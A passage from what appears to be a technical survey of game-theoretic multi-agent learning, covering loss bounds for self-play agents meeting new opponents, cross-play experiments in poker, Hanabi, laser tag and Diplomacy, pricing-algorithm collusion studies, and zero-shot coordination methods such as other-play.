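Only opponents that don't play an equilibrium strategy endanger player 0. If player 0 defends with any positive probability, each attacker does strictly better by attacking the other attacker. Always relaxing is a best response for player 0 only when nobody attacks it. The attackers therefore attack each other in every equilibrium, and attackers taken from any of these equilibria would not attack player 0.

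### Bounding the loss

In Offense-Defense, player 1 would like to attack player 0 in their two-player game, and only the game against player 2 makes this unprofitable. MacQueen and Wright measure this tension with γ (a letter Sychrovský and colleagues use for the CCE gap). A profile is γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ in any one two-player game by changing strategy, counting only that game's payoff. "Subgame" here means one of the two-player games, not a later stage of a sequential game. In Offense-Defense, γ = β for the profile in which player 0 relaxes.

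If players could choose a separate action for each opponent, as a chess master does when playing several people at once, γ would be zero at every equilibrium. A player could then do better against one opponent without doing worse against the others, so any equilibrium of the whole game would also be an equilibrium of each two-player game within it. Positive values of γ arise because players must use the same action against several opponents.

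Suppose every equilibrium of a constant-sum polymatrix game is γ-subgame stable. By a result of Cai and colleagues, we can treat each of the two-player games as constant-sum too. In each one, player i loses what its opponent gains, which is at most γ. Player i's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in these games, so the opponents do the most damage when each minimises player i's payoff in its own game. The vulnerability of player i's marginal strategy is therefore at most (n − 1)γ. In Offense-Defense this bound is 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

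A computer can find γ without listing all the equilibria by solving one linear program for each pair of players and each possible deviation. Each program finds the CCE that makes the deviation most attractive. This works because the marginals of every CCE are an equilibrium in these games and the CCE conditions are linear. The time needed is polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

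Few real games are exactly of this type. A game is within δ of a constant-sum polymatrix game Ǧ if every player's payoff differs by at most δ between the two games, for every combination of actions. MacQueen and Wright then derive the following results for any CCE of the original game:

1. It is a 2δ-CCE of Ǧ, because the payoff from following the signal and the payoff from a fixed action can each shift by δ.
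2. Its marginal strategies are a 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of Ǧ, by the theorem for polymatrix games.
3. Translating the payoffs back adds another 2δ, so the marginal strategies are a 2(n + 1)δ-Nash equilibrium of the original game.

If every 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of Ǧ is also γ-subgame stable, player i can lose at most (n − 1)γ in Ǧ. In the original game, its learned payoff may be δ higher and its worst payoff δ lower, so

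vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

With two players, the smallest possible δ is a quarter of the range of their total payoff. In a version of matching pennies where the total varies between 0.98 and 1.02, δ is 0.01. The marginal strategies are then a 0.04-Nash equilibrium of Ǧ, so γ is at most 0.04 and the bound on the incentive to deviate is 0.06. In the crossing game, the total varies from 0 to 12, so δ is 3 and the bound is 18, although no payoff in the game exceeds 7. The theorem is useful for games of nearly pure conflict but of little use for games in which players gain by coordinating.

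The bound depends on several conditions:

- The same game Ǧ must have both a small δ and a small γ. The closest polymatrix game may not be the most stable one.
- The learner must have reached an exact CCE. If it reached only an ε-CCE, the same argument works, but the stability condition has to cover every n(ε + 2δ)-Nash equilibrium of Ǧ.
- Vulnerability, as before, leaves out whatever the players lost when the signal disappeared.
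- The new opponents don't correlate their actions with one another.

The last condition doesn't affect this bound. Against correlated opponents, player i's expected payoff is an average over their joint actions, so it can't be lower than the payoff against the worst of those joint actions, which the opponents can always play without a signal. The condition matters when the opponents come from a restricted set. For example, the player who bets on a mismatch earns 1/2 on average when the other two choose independently but 0 when they follow the same light.

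MacQueen also bounds a player's incentive to deviate when every player brings a strategy from a different training run. For an exact constant-sum polymatrix game, his bound is again (n − 1)γ. The proof assumes that pairing strategies from two ε-Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game gives another ε-Nash equilibrium, which isn't quite true. In matching pennies, one 0.2-Nash equilibrium has row playing *a* 50% of the time and column playing it 70% of the time. Another has row playing *a* 70% of the time and column playing it 50% of the time. If both play *a* 70% of the time, column gets 0.42 but could get 0.7 by always playing *b*, a gain of 0.28. A gain of up to 4ε is possible in principle, so a safe version of the bound is 4(n − 1)γ. The correction makes no difference if γ is zero.

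### Opponents that also trained by self-play

In Offense-Defense, only opponents that play no equilibrium strategy can hurt player 0. MacQueen and Wright prove a second theorem for the case in which all the opponents learned by self-play in their own runs. The bound is still (n − 1)γ + 2δ, but the conditions are weaker. The game has to be within δ of a polymatrix game only for the combinations of strategies that can arise when self-trained agents meet. The two-player games have to be stable only at the profiles that player i's own algorithm can learn. (The proof also needs the payoffs to be close at those learned profiles, which follows if everyone uses the same algorithm.)

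Their example is a card game called Bad Card. Three players each put β/2 into a pot. A dealer, who always gets 0, gives one of them a bad card and the other two good cards. The player with the bad card can fold or call. If they fold, everyone gets their money back. If they call, each of the others can fold or call, and the player with the bad card wins only if both others fold. The following table shows that player's payoff after calling.

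| | Second opponent calls | Second opponent folds |
|---|---|---|
| First opponent calls | −β | −β |
| First opponent folds | −β | β |

In a polymatrix game, this payoff would be the sum of one number that depends on the first opponent and another that depends on the second. The entries on one diagonal would then have the same sum as those on the other. Here the sums are 0 and −2β, so the game isn't polymatrix. (One end point of the game tree in MacQueen's thesis has −β/2 where the equations have −β, but the sums differ with either value.) Changing each of the four payoffs by at most δ reduces the 2β difference between the sums by at most 4δ, so δ is at least β/2, and the bound against arbitrary opponents is at least β.

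But players with good cards have no reason to fold, since calling always gives them a higher payoff. MacQueen and Wright state that removing these folds makes the game a constant-sum polymatrix game, but one more round of removal is needed. Without the folds, player 0 gets β/2 if the dealer gives player 1 the bad card and player 1 calls. This payoff depends jointly on the dealer and player 1, so no sum of two-player games involving player 0 can reproduce it. However, calling with a bad card now always loses β, so it is dominated too. Once it is removed, everyone always gets 0, and both γ and δ are zero.

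Self-trained agents that have dropped all these actions therefore can't lower one another's payoffs. In this game the strategy is even safe against every opponent, since a player who folds bad cards and calls with good ones never gets less than 0. The bound for arbitrary opponents doesn't reflect this because it includes distortions in parts of the game that a sensible player never reaches.

### Do no-regret learners drop dominated actions?

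The Bad Card argument requires learners to stop playing dominated actions. MacQueen and Wright write that no-external-regret learners play strictly dominated strategies with vanishing probability, but the cycle in Moulin and Vial's game showed that this isn't true of every such learner. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, describe a more extreme case, a CCE in which the players use only strictly dominated actions.

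The game is a coordination game in which each action also has a costly version. Suppose matching pays 1, and the costly versions of a and b work like the plain ones but cost the user 0.1. If both players follow a light, using costly a on green and costly b on red, each gets 0.9. The best fixed action is a plain one, which matches half the time and earns 0.5, so neither player has any external regret. But each would earn 0.1 more per round by using the plain version of the same action.

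According to Muller and colleagues, for every CCE there are no-regret learners whose play converges to it. In this game, two learners could alternate in step between costly a and costly b, each switching permanently to regret matching if its average regret was positive after any round from the second on. Each would have vanishing regret against any opponent, but when trained together they would never play a plain action.

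Whether a learner drops dominated actions therefore depends on how it chooses its next action. MacQueen's thesis requires the algorithm to give zero probability to actions with negative regret, a condition that the paper with Wright leaves out. Suppose an action always earns at least m less than some alternative. Its average regret is then at least m below the alternative's. Once the learner's largest average regret falls below m, the dominated action has negative regret and the learner stops playing it. The same argument then applies to actions that become dominated once others are gone.

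Regret matching meets this condition as long as some action has positive regret. If none does, the original rule allows any choice, including a dominated action. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk instead have the player repeat one fixed action in that case. If that action is dominated, the better alternative eventually has positive regret, and the player switches.

Hedge (exponential weights) never gives any action zero probability, but it too can drop dominated actions. In the version that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk discuss, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βₜ × its average payoff against the opponent's past play), where βₜ grows without limit. (This βₜ is unrelated to the stakes in Bad Card.) A dominated action is then at most exp(−βₜm) times as likely as its better alternative. With m = 0.1 and βₜ = 100, the ratio is about 0.00005. Learners whose conditional regret vanishes also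 drop dominated actions.

The argument for Bad Card requires a slightly different result, because the game has several moves. A complete plan that folds good cards is only weakly dominated, since it earns the same as calling whenever the player with the bad card folds. Folding is strictly worse only once a player reaches the decision to fold or call. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for poker, runs regret matching separately at each decision point. MacQueen cites a result by Gibson that CFR plays strictly dominated actions with vanishing probability, including actions that become dominated only after other dominated actions are removed. The argument therefore holds for CFR, but not for every no-external-regret learner.

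In an exact constant-sum polymatrix game, the marginals of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to a strictly dominated action, so the marginals don't either, whichever algorithm produced the CCE.

The learning rule can also preserve payoffs in games far from zero-sum. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in two-player potential games, such as the coordination game, the marginal strategies of regret matching and similar rules approach the set of Nash equilibria. The learners' largest regret also approaches exactly zero, so each earns as much in training as its best fixed action would have. The separated strategies earn the same amount at a Nash equilibrium, so separating them loses no payoff in the limit. Following the light in the coordination game is a CCE with a largest regret of −1/2, so these learners never converge to it.

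Fictitious play has no such guarantee, because it doesn't always make regret vanish. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a coordination game in which matching on L gives the row player 1 and the column player √2, matching on R gives the row player √2 and the column player 1, and a mismatch gives both 0. If the players start with different actions, they always switch at the same moment, so they never match and each gets 0 throughout training. Their action frequencies still approach the mixed equilibrium, and each gets about 0.59 on average once they play those frequencies independently.

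## Measured results for agents that meet players from other training runs

Few games are exactly of the type in which strategies stay safe when separated from their training partners, so researchers have also paired agents from separate training runs and measured what they lose. This test is called cross-play, and losses in it can come from different equilibria, lost correlation or overfitting. Agents overfit when they learn replies that suit only their training partner, although other replies would have worked as well with that partner and better with strangers. For example, a driver whose partner always stops at red may never learn to brake for someone who doesn't, although learning to do so would not have lowered the driver's score in training.

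Researchers can detect lost correlation by comparing the payoff during training with the payoff when strategies from the same run play one another independently. A mismatch between runs shows up when agents are tested with partners from the same run and with partners from different runs. The mismatch can come from the runs reaching different equilibria or from overfitting. Telling these apart also requires knowing whether the training partners were at an equilibrium and whether another strategy would have done well with both the old partner and the new one. Many studies report only the comparison between same-run and different-run partners.

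### Poker and a signalling game

MacQueen and Wright tested a three-player version of Leduc poker with an eight-card deck, one private card per player and one public card. They trained the players with CFR+, a faster version of the poker method CFR. CFR+ is deterministic, so they varied the runs by starting each one with random regrets between 0 and 0.001. Each run lasted 1,000 iterations and produced a profile, which is one strategy for each player. They divided 900 profiles into 30 sets of 30. Within each set, taking each player's strategy from any of the 30 runs gives 30³ = 27,000 match-ups.

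For each set, an algorithm called SGDecompose looked for a constant-sum polymatrix game that was close to Leduc poker on those match-ups:

1. It starts with one two-player game for each pair of players and sets all the payoffs to zero. It stores one player's payoffs and a constant, and gives the other player the constant minus the first player's payoff, so each game always stays constant-sum.
2. In each two-player game, it finds the best reply to every learned strategy.
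3. It adjusts the payoffs by gradient descent to reduce two errors, with equal weight on each. One is the difference between the players' payoffs in the fitted game and in real Leduc poker. The other is what players could gain from best replies in the two-player games.
4. After 200 repetitions of steps 2 and 3, it outputs the largest remaining payoff difference as δ and the largest remaining gain as γ.

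Over the 30 sets, δ averaged 0.009 and never exceeded 0.021, while γ averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.009. With three players, the bound on vulnerability is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 on average. MacQueen and Wright calculated the largest vulnerability in each set directly. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times the measured values, and 2.51 times on average. The most any player lost was therefore typically about 0.01, in a game where the usual ante is 1.

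The bounds had to hold, because δ and γ are the largest errors on the same match-ups that MacQueen and Wright used to measure vulnerability. Both numbers are small, which is more informative because it means that, for these strategies, three-player Leduc poker is almost a sum of two-player games of pure conflict. This explains why the players lost so little when they exchanged opponents.

Losing correlation did little harm. When the players used their strategies independently, none could gain more than 0.013 by deviating. With ordinary CFR, the gain from deviating was at most 0.017 after 10,000 iterations. In 2010, Abou Risk and Szafron had found a gain of 0.130 after 100 million iterations, which suggested that CFR doesn't get close to equilibrium in this game.

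However, the runs in each set were fairly similar. MacQueen and Wright compared how often two profiles reach each possible ending of a hand, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In each set, the most different pair of profiles scored between 0.21 and 0.26. The set with the most diverse strategies also had the highest vulnerability, so runs with more varied starting points might have lost more.

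MacQueen and Wright wanted to explain why self-play had worked in a much larger game, six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2019 that an agent based on self-play had beaten professionals at it, although no theorem guaranteed this. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players, whether human or trained, keep to a part of the game that is close to a stable constant-sum polymatrix game. The Leduc result makes this plausible, but hold 'em is too large for them to calculate δ or γ there. The Leduc opponents also all came from one algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how its strategies would do against people. With six players, the bound on the loss is 5γ + 2δ, which would be 0.038 at the average Leduc values instead of 0.026.

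MacQueen and Wright's other experiment uses Tiny Hanabi, a small variant of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Chance deals hand A or hand B with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then sends one of two signals, and players 2 and 3 each choose a or b. All three players get 1 if both choices match the hand, and 0 otherwise. Either signal can come to mean A, so there are two possible conventions. They ran CFR 30 times from different random starting points, and some runs learned one convention while others learned the other. When players from runs with opposite conventions played together, their payoff fell from about 1 to about 0, a vulnerability of about 1.

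This loss occurred because the players had learned different equilibria. The signal is a move in the game, so the players still have it after they leave their partners, but they disagree about its meaning. The average loss is smaller than this worst case. If half the runs learn each convention, three players from different runs get 1/4 on average.

SGDecompose fitted Tiny Hanabi with a game in which every payoff is 0.5. The real payoffs are 0 and 1, so δ is 0.5. Nothing a player does changes its payoff in the fitted game, so γ is zero and the bound is 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. This matches the measured vulnerability, but the fit is trivial, because one can approximate any game by giving each player a constant payoff halfway between its highest and lowest. The resulting bound means only that a payoff between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1.

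No other fit could have given a smaller bound, though. The players lost about 1, so the theorem requires 2γ + 2δ to be at least about 1 for every constant-sum polymatrix game. MacQueen and Wright ran this experiment to see whether games in which self-play fails have high values of δ and γ, but their theorem already implies that at least one of the two must be high in such games.

### Laser tag and Diplomacy

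Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had found losses between runs in larger games some years earlier. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained pairs of agents by independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. In their laser tag game, two agents move around a grid and see only the area near them. An agent scores a point when it hits the other twice with a light beam, and the other then returns to a starting position.

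To measure the loss, they introduced joint-policy correlation. They trained several pairs that differed only in the random seed, then had every first player play 100 episodes with every second player. This gives a table with partners from the same run on the diagonal and partners from different runs everywhere else. If D̄ is the average total reward on the diagonal and Ō the average off it, the proportional loss is

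R₋ = (D̄ − Ō)/D̄

| Game | Same run | Different runs | Loss | Loss after training with varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

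For the middle map, the published averages actually give losses of 60.7% and 13.1%. The loss in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw less of it. In one of the other two games the agents collected apples, and in the other both had to reach a destination. These games showed almost no loss, which Lanctot and colleagues presume is because neither task required coordination.

The agents in the last column were trained at several levels. Agents at level 0 act at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. On the largest map, this method reduced the reward from 20.15 to 18.72 with partners from the same run, but nearly tripled it, from 5.71 to 15.90, with other partners.

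Despite its name, joint-policy correlation measures a mismatch between runs, not the loss of a signal or of a shared training history. Pairs on and off the diagonal both use finished policies, so any correlation that came from learning together is missing from both averages. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the mismatch to overfitting, and the success of varied training partners fits this explanation. But varied partners could also have led separate runs towards the same equilibrium, and the averages don't show whether the original pairs were at an equilibrium.

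The measure also adds the two players' rewards, so in laser tag a loss means fewer successful hits in total. The only penalty for being hit is a return to a starting position, so a pair could do well in training by taking turns to hit each other. Some of the loss may occur because this turn-taking breaks down when agents meet players from other runs.

Diplomacy gives clearer evidence of different equilibria. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres and give their orders simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk. One unit can support another's attack only if its order matches the attack exactly, so allies have to choose the same plan. A player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. Equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

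*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human games. On every turn, DORA estimates an equilibrium among a sample of plausible actions and plays its own part of it. Two neural networks, which propose actions and estimate the value of positions, learn from the results. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. The table shows results from the full game, with one agent facing six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The human-based agent uses a version of DORA's method that started from networks trained on human games.

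| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-based agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-based agent | 2.2% |
| DORA | Second DORA run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA run | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone DORA playing among SearchBots scored somewhat below average, while a lone SearchBot playing among DORAs scored almost nothing. DORA could beat some human-like players, scoring 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates people. SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

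The match between the two DORA runs is the most informative because they differed only in the random seed. Each scored well below 14.3% among copies of the other. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* suggests that the runs reached different equilibria, each with its own way of matching attacks and supports. Weak play can't fully explain the results because both runs scored low, and lost correlation can't explain them because each DORA agent chooses its moves independently even among its own copies.

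This explanation assumes that DORA gets close to an equilibrium, which is doubtful. In the two-player version, an agent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time. An equilibrium strategy would not lose that often. Training may also stop far from equilibrium with seven players, in which case some of the loss between runs could be due to overfitting.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that a complex game may have any number of conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few. Their agent, Diplodocus, also learns by self-play, but each player in training maximises

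uᵢ(π) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

Here π is the profile of all players' strategies, πᵢ is player i's own strategy, and τᵢ is a strategy that imitates human play. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. When Diplodocus plays, it assumes that the other players stay close to human play but uses a small λ for itself. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one bot and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. This result fits the explanation by conventions, but a model of human play also helps an agent exploit human mistakes.

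### Opponents that are not at an equilibrium

An agent's opponents may not have trained by self-play. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang et al., 2024) shows how self-play can then fail even in very simple games. In the paper's majority-vote game, three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A player that learned to choose 0 loses 1 in every round against two opponents that learned to choose 1.

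The game is zero-sum but not polymatrix, for the same reason as Bad Card. When a player chooses 0, its payoffs add up to −1 across the two cases where its opponents agree and to 1 across the two where they disagree. In a polymatrix game, these sums would be equal.

In the experiment, each opponent chose 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. Always choosing 1 then earns 0.49 × 0.51 − 0.49² ≈ 0.01 per round, and always choosing 0 loses about 0.01. Ge and colleagues ran each training method 100 times:

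| Method | Share of runs that ended at 0 |
|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% |
| Self-play that starts from the opponents' strategy | 48% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving that strategy | 42–50% |
| Hedge against the actual opponents | 0% |

Even when self-play started from the opponents' own strategy, it ended at the wrong action, and so the wrong equilibrium for those opponents, about half the time. As in the coordination game, an early lead for either action tends to grow because the learner trains against copies of itself. The loss here is only 0.01 per round because the opponents play each action with probability close to one half.

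In the second game, 30 players each choose A, B or C. If more than 20% choose A, then B beats both other actions and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats both other actions and B beats A. Each opponent chose A with probability 0.399, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.001. Against these opponents, B is the best action and earns 1 per round. Agents trained with every version of self-play ended up choosing C, which is an equilibrium if everyone plays it, and lost 12.67 per round against these opponents. Overfitting is the closest description of this loss, because the agents had trained against copies of themselves and then met a different population. The loss did not involve a clash between two equilibria or a missing signal.

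Ge and colleagues propose training against the opponents' observed behaviour instead of against copies of the learner. They aim for the learner to average at least an equal share, C/n, in a symmetric game with n players whose payoffs add up to C. If C is zero and all the opponents use the same fixed strategy, a learner that copied them would average 0 by symmetry, so its best action averages at least 0. Over T rounds, the Hedge algorithm does almost as well as the best fixed action, with an average shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In the experiments, Hedge found the best action in both games.

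The guarantee requires the opponents to all use the same strategy and not to change it too quickly. No strategy chosen in advance can replace learning about the opponents. In the majority-vote game, a player that tosses a fair coin averages −1/2 against two opponents that always choose 0, and any other strategy can do worse. Ge and colleagues argue that both conditions are realistic on a large gaming site. If a player meets n − 1 random opponents from a pool of N, its expected payoff is within 2(n − 2)²/N of what it would get if they all used the pool's average strategy. For a four-player game with a pool of 1,000 and payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 0.008.

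The experiments assumed that the learner already knew the opponents' strategy exactly. The strategies it learned were also no safer against new opponents. In the majority-vote game, an opponent chosen to exploit the learner could still make it lose 1 per round.

### Pricing algorithms that stop colluding

In the games above, players are worse off when learned coordination breaks down. When sellers have learned to keep prices high, the breakdown may benefit their customers. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers that repeatedly set prices with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Each seller sees both prices from the previous round and chooses one of 20 prices. Their collusion index is

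M = (average profit − Nash profit) / (joint maximum profit − Nash profit)

where Nash profit is what the sellers earn at the equilibrium of a single round. The index is 0 at that equilibrium and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopolist that owned both firms.

Sellers that trained together reached an average index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other temporarily lowered its prices too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. But learning took more than two million rounds on average, or almost four years at one price per minute. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore expect firms to train their algorithms in simulation before using them against rivals they have never met.

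When sellers from training runs that differed only in the random seed played each other with learning switched off, the index fell to about zero and stayed there however long they played. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, the index fell by 72% on average.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting. They compared two pairs of sellers that had reached the same high price but reacted differently to other prices. One pair returned to the high price from any starting prices, while the other sometimes settled at different prices. When the researchers matched a seller from one pair with a seller from the other, the new pairs never settled at the high price, whatever the starting prices.

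Many different strategies can support the same high prices in a repeated game, so the two pairs might also have been at different equilibria. Eschenbaum and colleagues point out that the algorithms may not have learned equilibrium strategies. The main test also gave sellers new partners and random starting prices at the same time. Some sellers might not have returned to high prices from that start even with their old partners. For those sellers, part of the drop would come from losing the shared price history, which is a loss of correlation.

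*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) questions whether such pricing algorithms collude at all. It also exposes two trained sellers to a price shock and finds that they may simply have learned to return to their usual price after a disturbance. If so, their high prices don't depend on a threat to punish a rival that undercuts them.

Sellers can learn high prices that survive a change of partner. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller see only its own previous price, the index was almost the same with new partners as in training, and it was high in the markets with higher costs. Such a seller can't react to its rival, so it has fewer specific replies to overfit. But it also can't punish a price cut, because its future prices are the same whatever its rival does. Unless both prices are already at the one-round equilibrium, at least one seller could therefore earn more by changing its price.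 The high-price strategies work with sellers of the same design but are not an equilibrium. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

Continued learning can also restore high prices. When re-paired sellers resumed learning, they eventually recovered most of their extra profit, though this again took a very large number of rounds. Each seller's average gain, on the same scale as the index, was between 0.65 and 0.88 for every combination of costs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites evidence from real markets that pricing software can raise margins. In German petrol markets with two local sellers, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software, while prices didn't change where there was only one seller. The same overview notes that researchers dispute how large the threat is in other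 markets, and *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) still counts algorithmic collusion among the main concerns about pricing algorithms.

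## Training agents to choose the same equilibrium independently

Agents from separate training runs would coordinate if every run ended at the same equilibrium. Game theorists have long studied how players who can't talk beforehand might make the same choice, and all of their answers require the players to already have something in common.

### What the players must share

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a friend in New York City without agreeing on a place first. Many chose Grand Central Station. Payoffs can't explain this, since any place works if both people go there. The station was a focal point, which players can use only if they have the same names for their options and the same sense of which option stands out.

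Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) works from payoffs instead. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, so stag is payoff-dominant. Risk dominance compares what a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A player loses 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 − 0 = 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The product of the two players' losses is 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. Hare is also the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal.

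Harsanyi and Selten give payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict. Players who rely on their theory have to know one another's payoffs and use the same criterion. If one player follows payoff dominance and the other follows risk dominance, the first hunts stag alone and gets 0.

Neither criterion chooses between a and b in the coordination game, where both have the same payoff. The theory also requires that the choice not depend on the names of the players or actions. This rules out both a and b and leaves the equilibrium in which each player flips a fair coin, which has an expected payoff of 1/2. In the battle of the sexes, the product of the losses is 2 for either concert, so it doesn't favor one over the other. The same requirement then leaves the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3.

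Crawford and Haller, in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), studied players who repeatedly play the same coordination game without common names for their actions. With two actions, they can choose at random until they match, then keep repeating those choices. With three actions, they need at most two rounds to match, because if their first choices differ, both can switch to the action neither has used. The players can use the history of play instead of names to tell the actions apart, but they must both use it in the same way.

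### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, apply the idea of play without names to trained agents. In zero-shot coordination, developers agree on a learning algorithm, train their agents separately, and then test how well the agents work together when first paired. The developers don't share names for the game's states and actions.

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. Self-play always trains agents to pull one of the nine, so agents from different runs match only 1/9 of the time.

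Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the agents use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-play uses the symmetries of the game, which are the relabellings φ that leave its rules and rewards unchanged, and maximises

J_OP(π) = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn uniformly from the symmetries

In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that always pulls one of these levers meets a relabelled partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it earns 1/9, or about 0.11. Every relabelling leaves the 0.9 lever where it is, so two agents that pull it earn 0.9. If both pull that lever with probability q and one of the others otherwise, the objective is

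0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

which is largest at q = 1. If all ten levers paid 1, strangers could expect only 0.1, so lowering one reward makes them much better off. Payoff dominance would point to the nine better levers without choosing among them.

Other-play requires only a small change to self-play:

1. The developer lists the symmetries of the game.
2. At the start of each training game, the program draws a relabelling for each agent separately.
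3. Each agent sees and acts on its own relabelled version of the game.
4. The agents learn from the shared reward as usual.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players build one stack of cards per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. The rules are the same for every colour, so the five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game.

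They started from SAD, the best self-play method for Hanabi at the time, and trained 12 agents for each version, using four network designs and three random seeds.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents from the same method |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

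Other-play greatly increased the score with new partners and barely lowered it with the old ones. An extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown, did the same. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best recent methods have surpassed these results, scoring above 24 with new partners.

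Twenty members of a board-game club played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, so its scores with those agents poorly predicted its scores with people.

Other-play doesn't remove every convention. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule stays the same however the colours are swapped, so averaging over relabellings doesn't lower its score.

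### When other-play has several solutions

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that other-play can itself have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other. In the paper's example, two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They receive a reward of 1 when their choices match and −1 when they don't, and each agent sees the other's first choice before the second round.

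Without names for the levers, the agents can only choose at random in the first round, for an average reward of 0. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Either plan gives an average reward of 1/2, because the agents get 1 in the second round half the time and average 0 otherwise. If one agent plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average reward is −1/2.

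Relabelling can't separate the two plans because each relabelling applies to the whole game. If the levers swap names, an agent that repeated its choice still repeats it. In the experiments, other-play learned both plans about equally well. If half the runs learned each plan, agents from different runs would average 0, which is no better than choosing at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this problem may explain why plain other-play lost more than 8 points in Hanabi when agents changed partners. If so, better optimisation of the same objective won't recover those points.

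Their remedy is a rule for breaking ties that doesn't depend on names:

1. Each developer trains several agent pairs by other-play, up to 32 in the experiments.
2. A program rewrites the records of their games without names, so that the first action to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on.
3. A neural network with random weights, which all developers generate from the same random seed, assigns a number to each record.
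4. Each developer keeps the pair with the highest average number.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is the best possible algorithm for developers who share no names, and that no developer gains by abandoning it if the others use it. In both of their test games, agents chosen this way scored close to the theoretical maximum with new partners.

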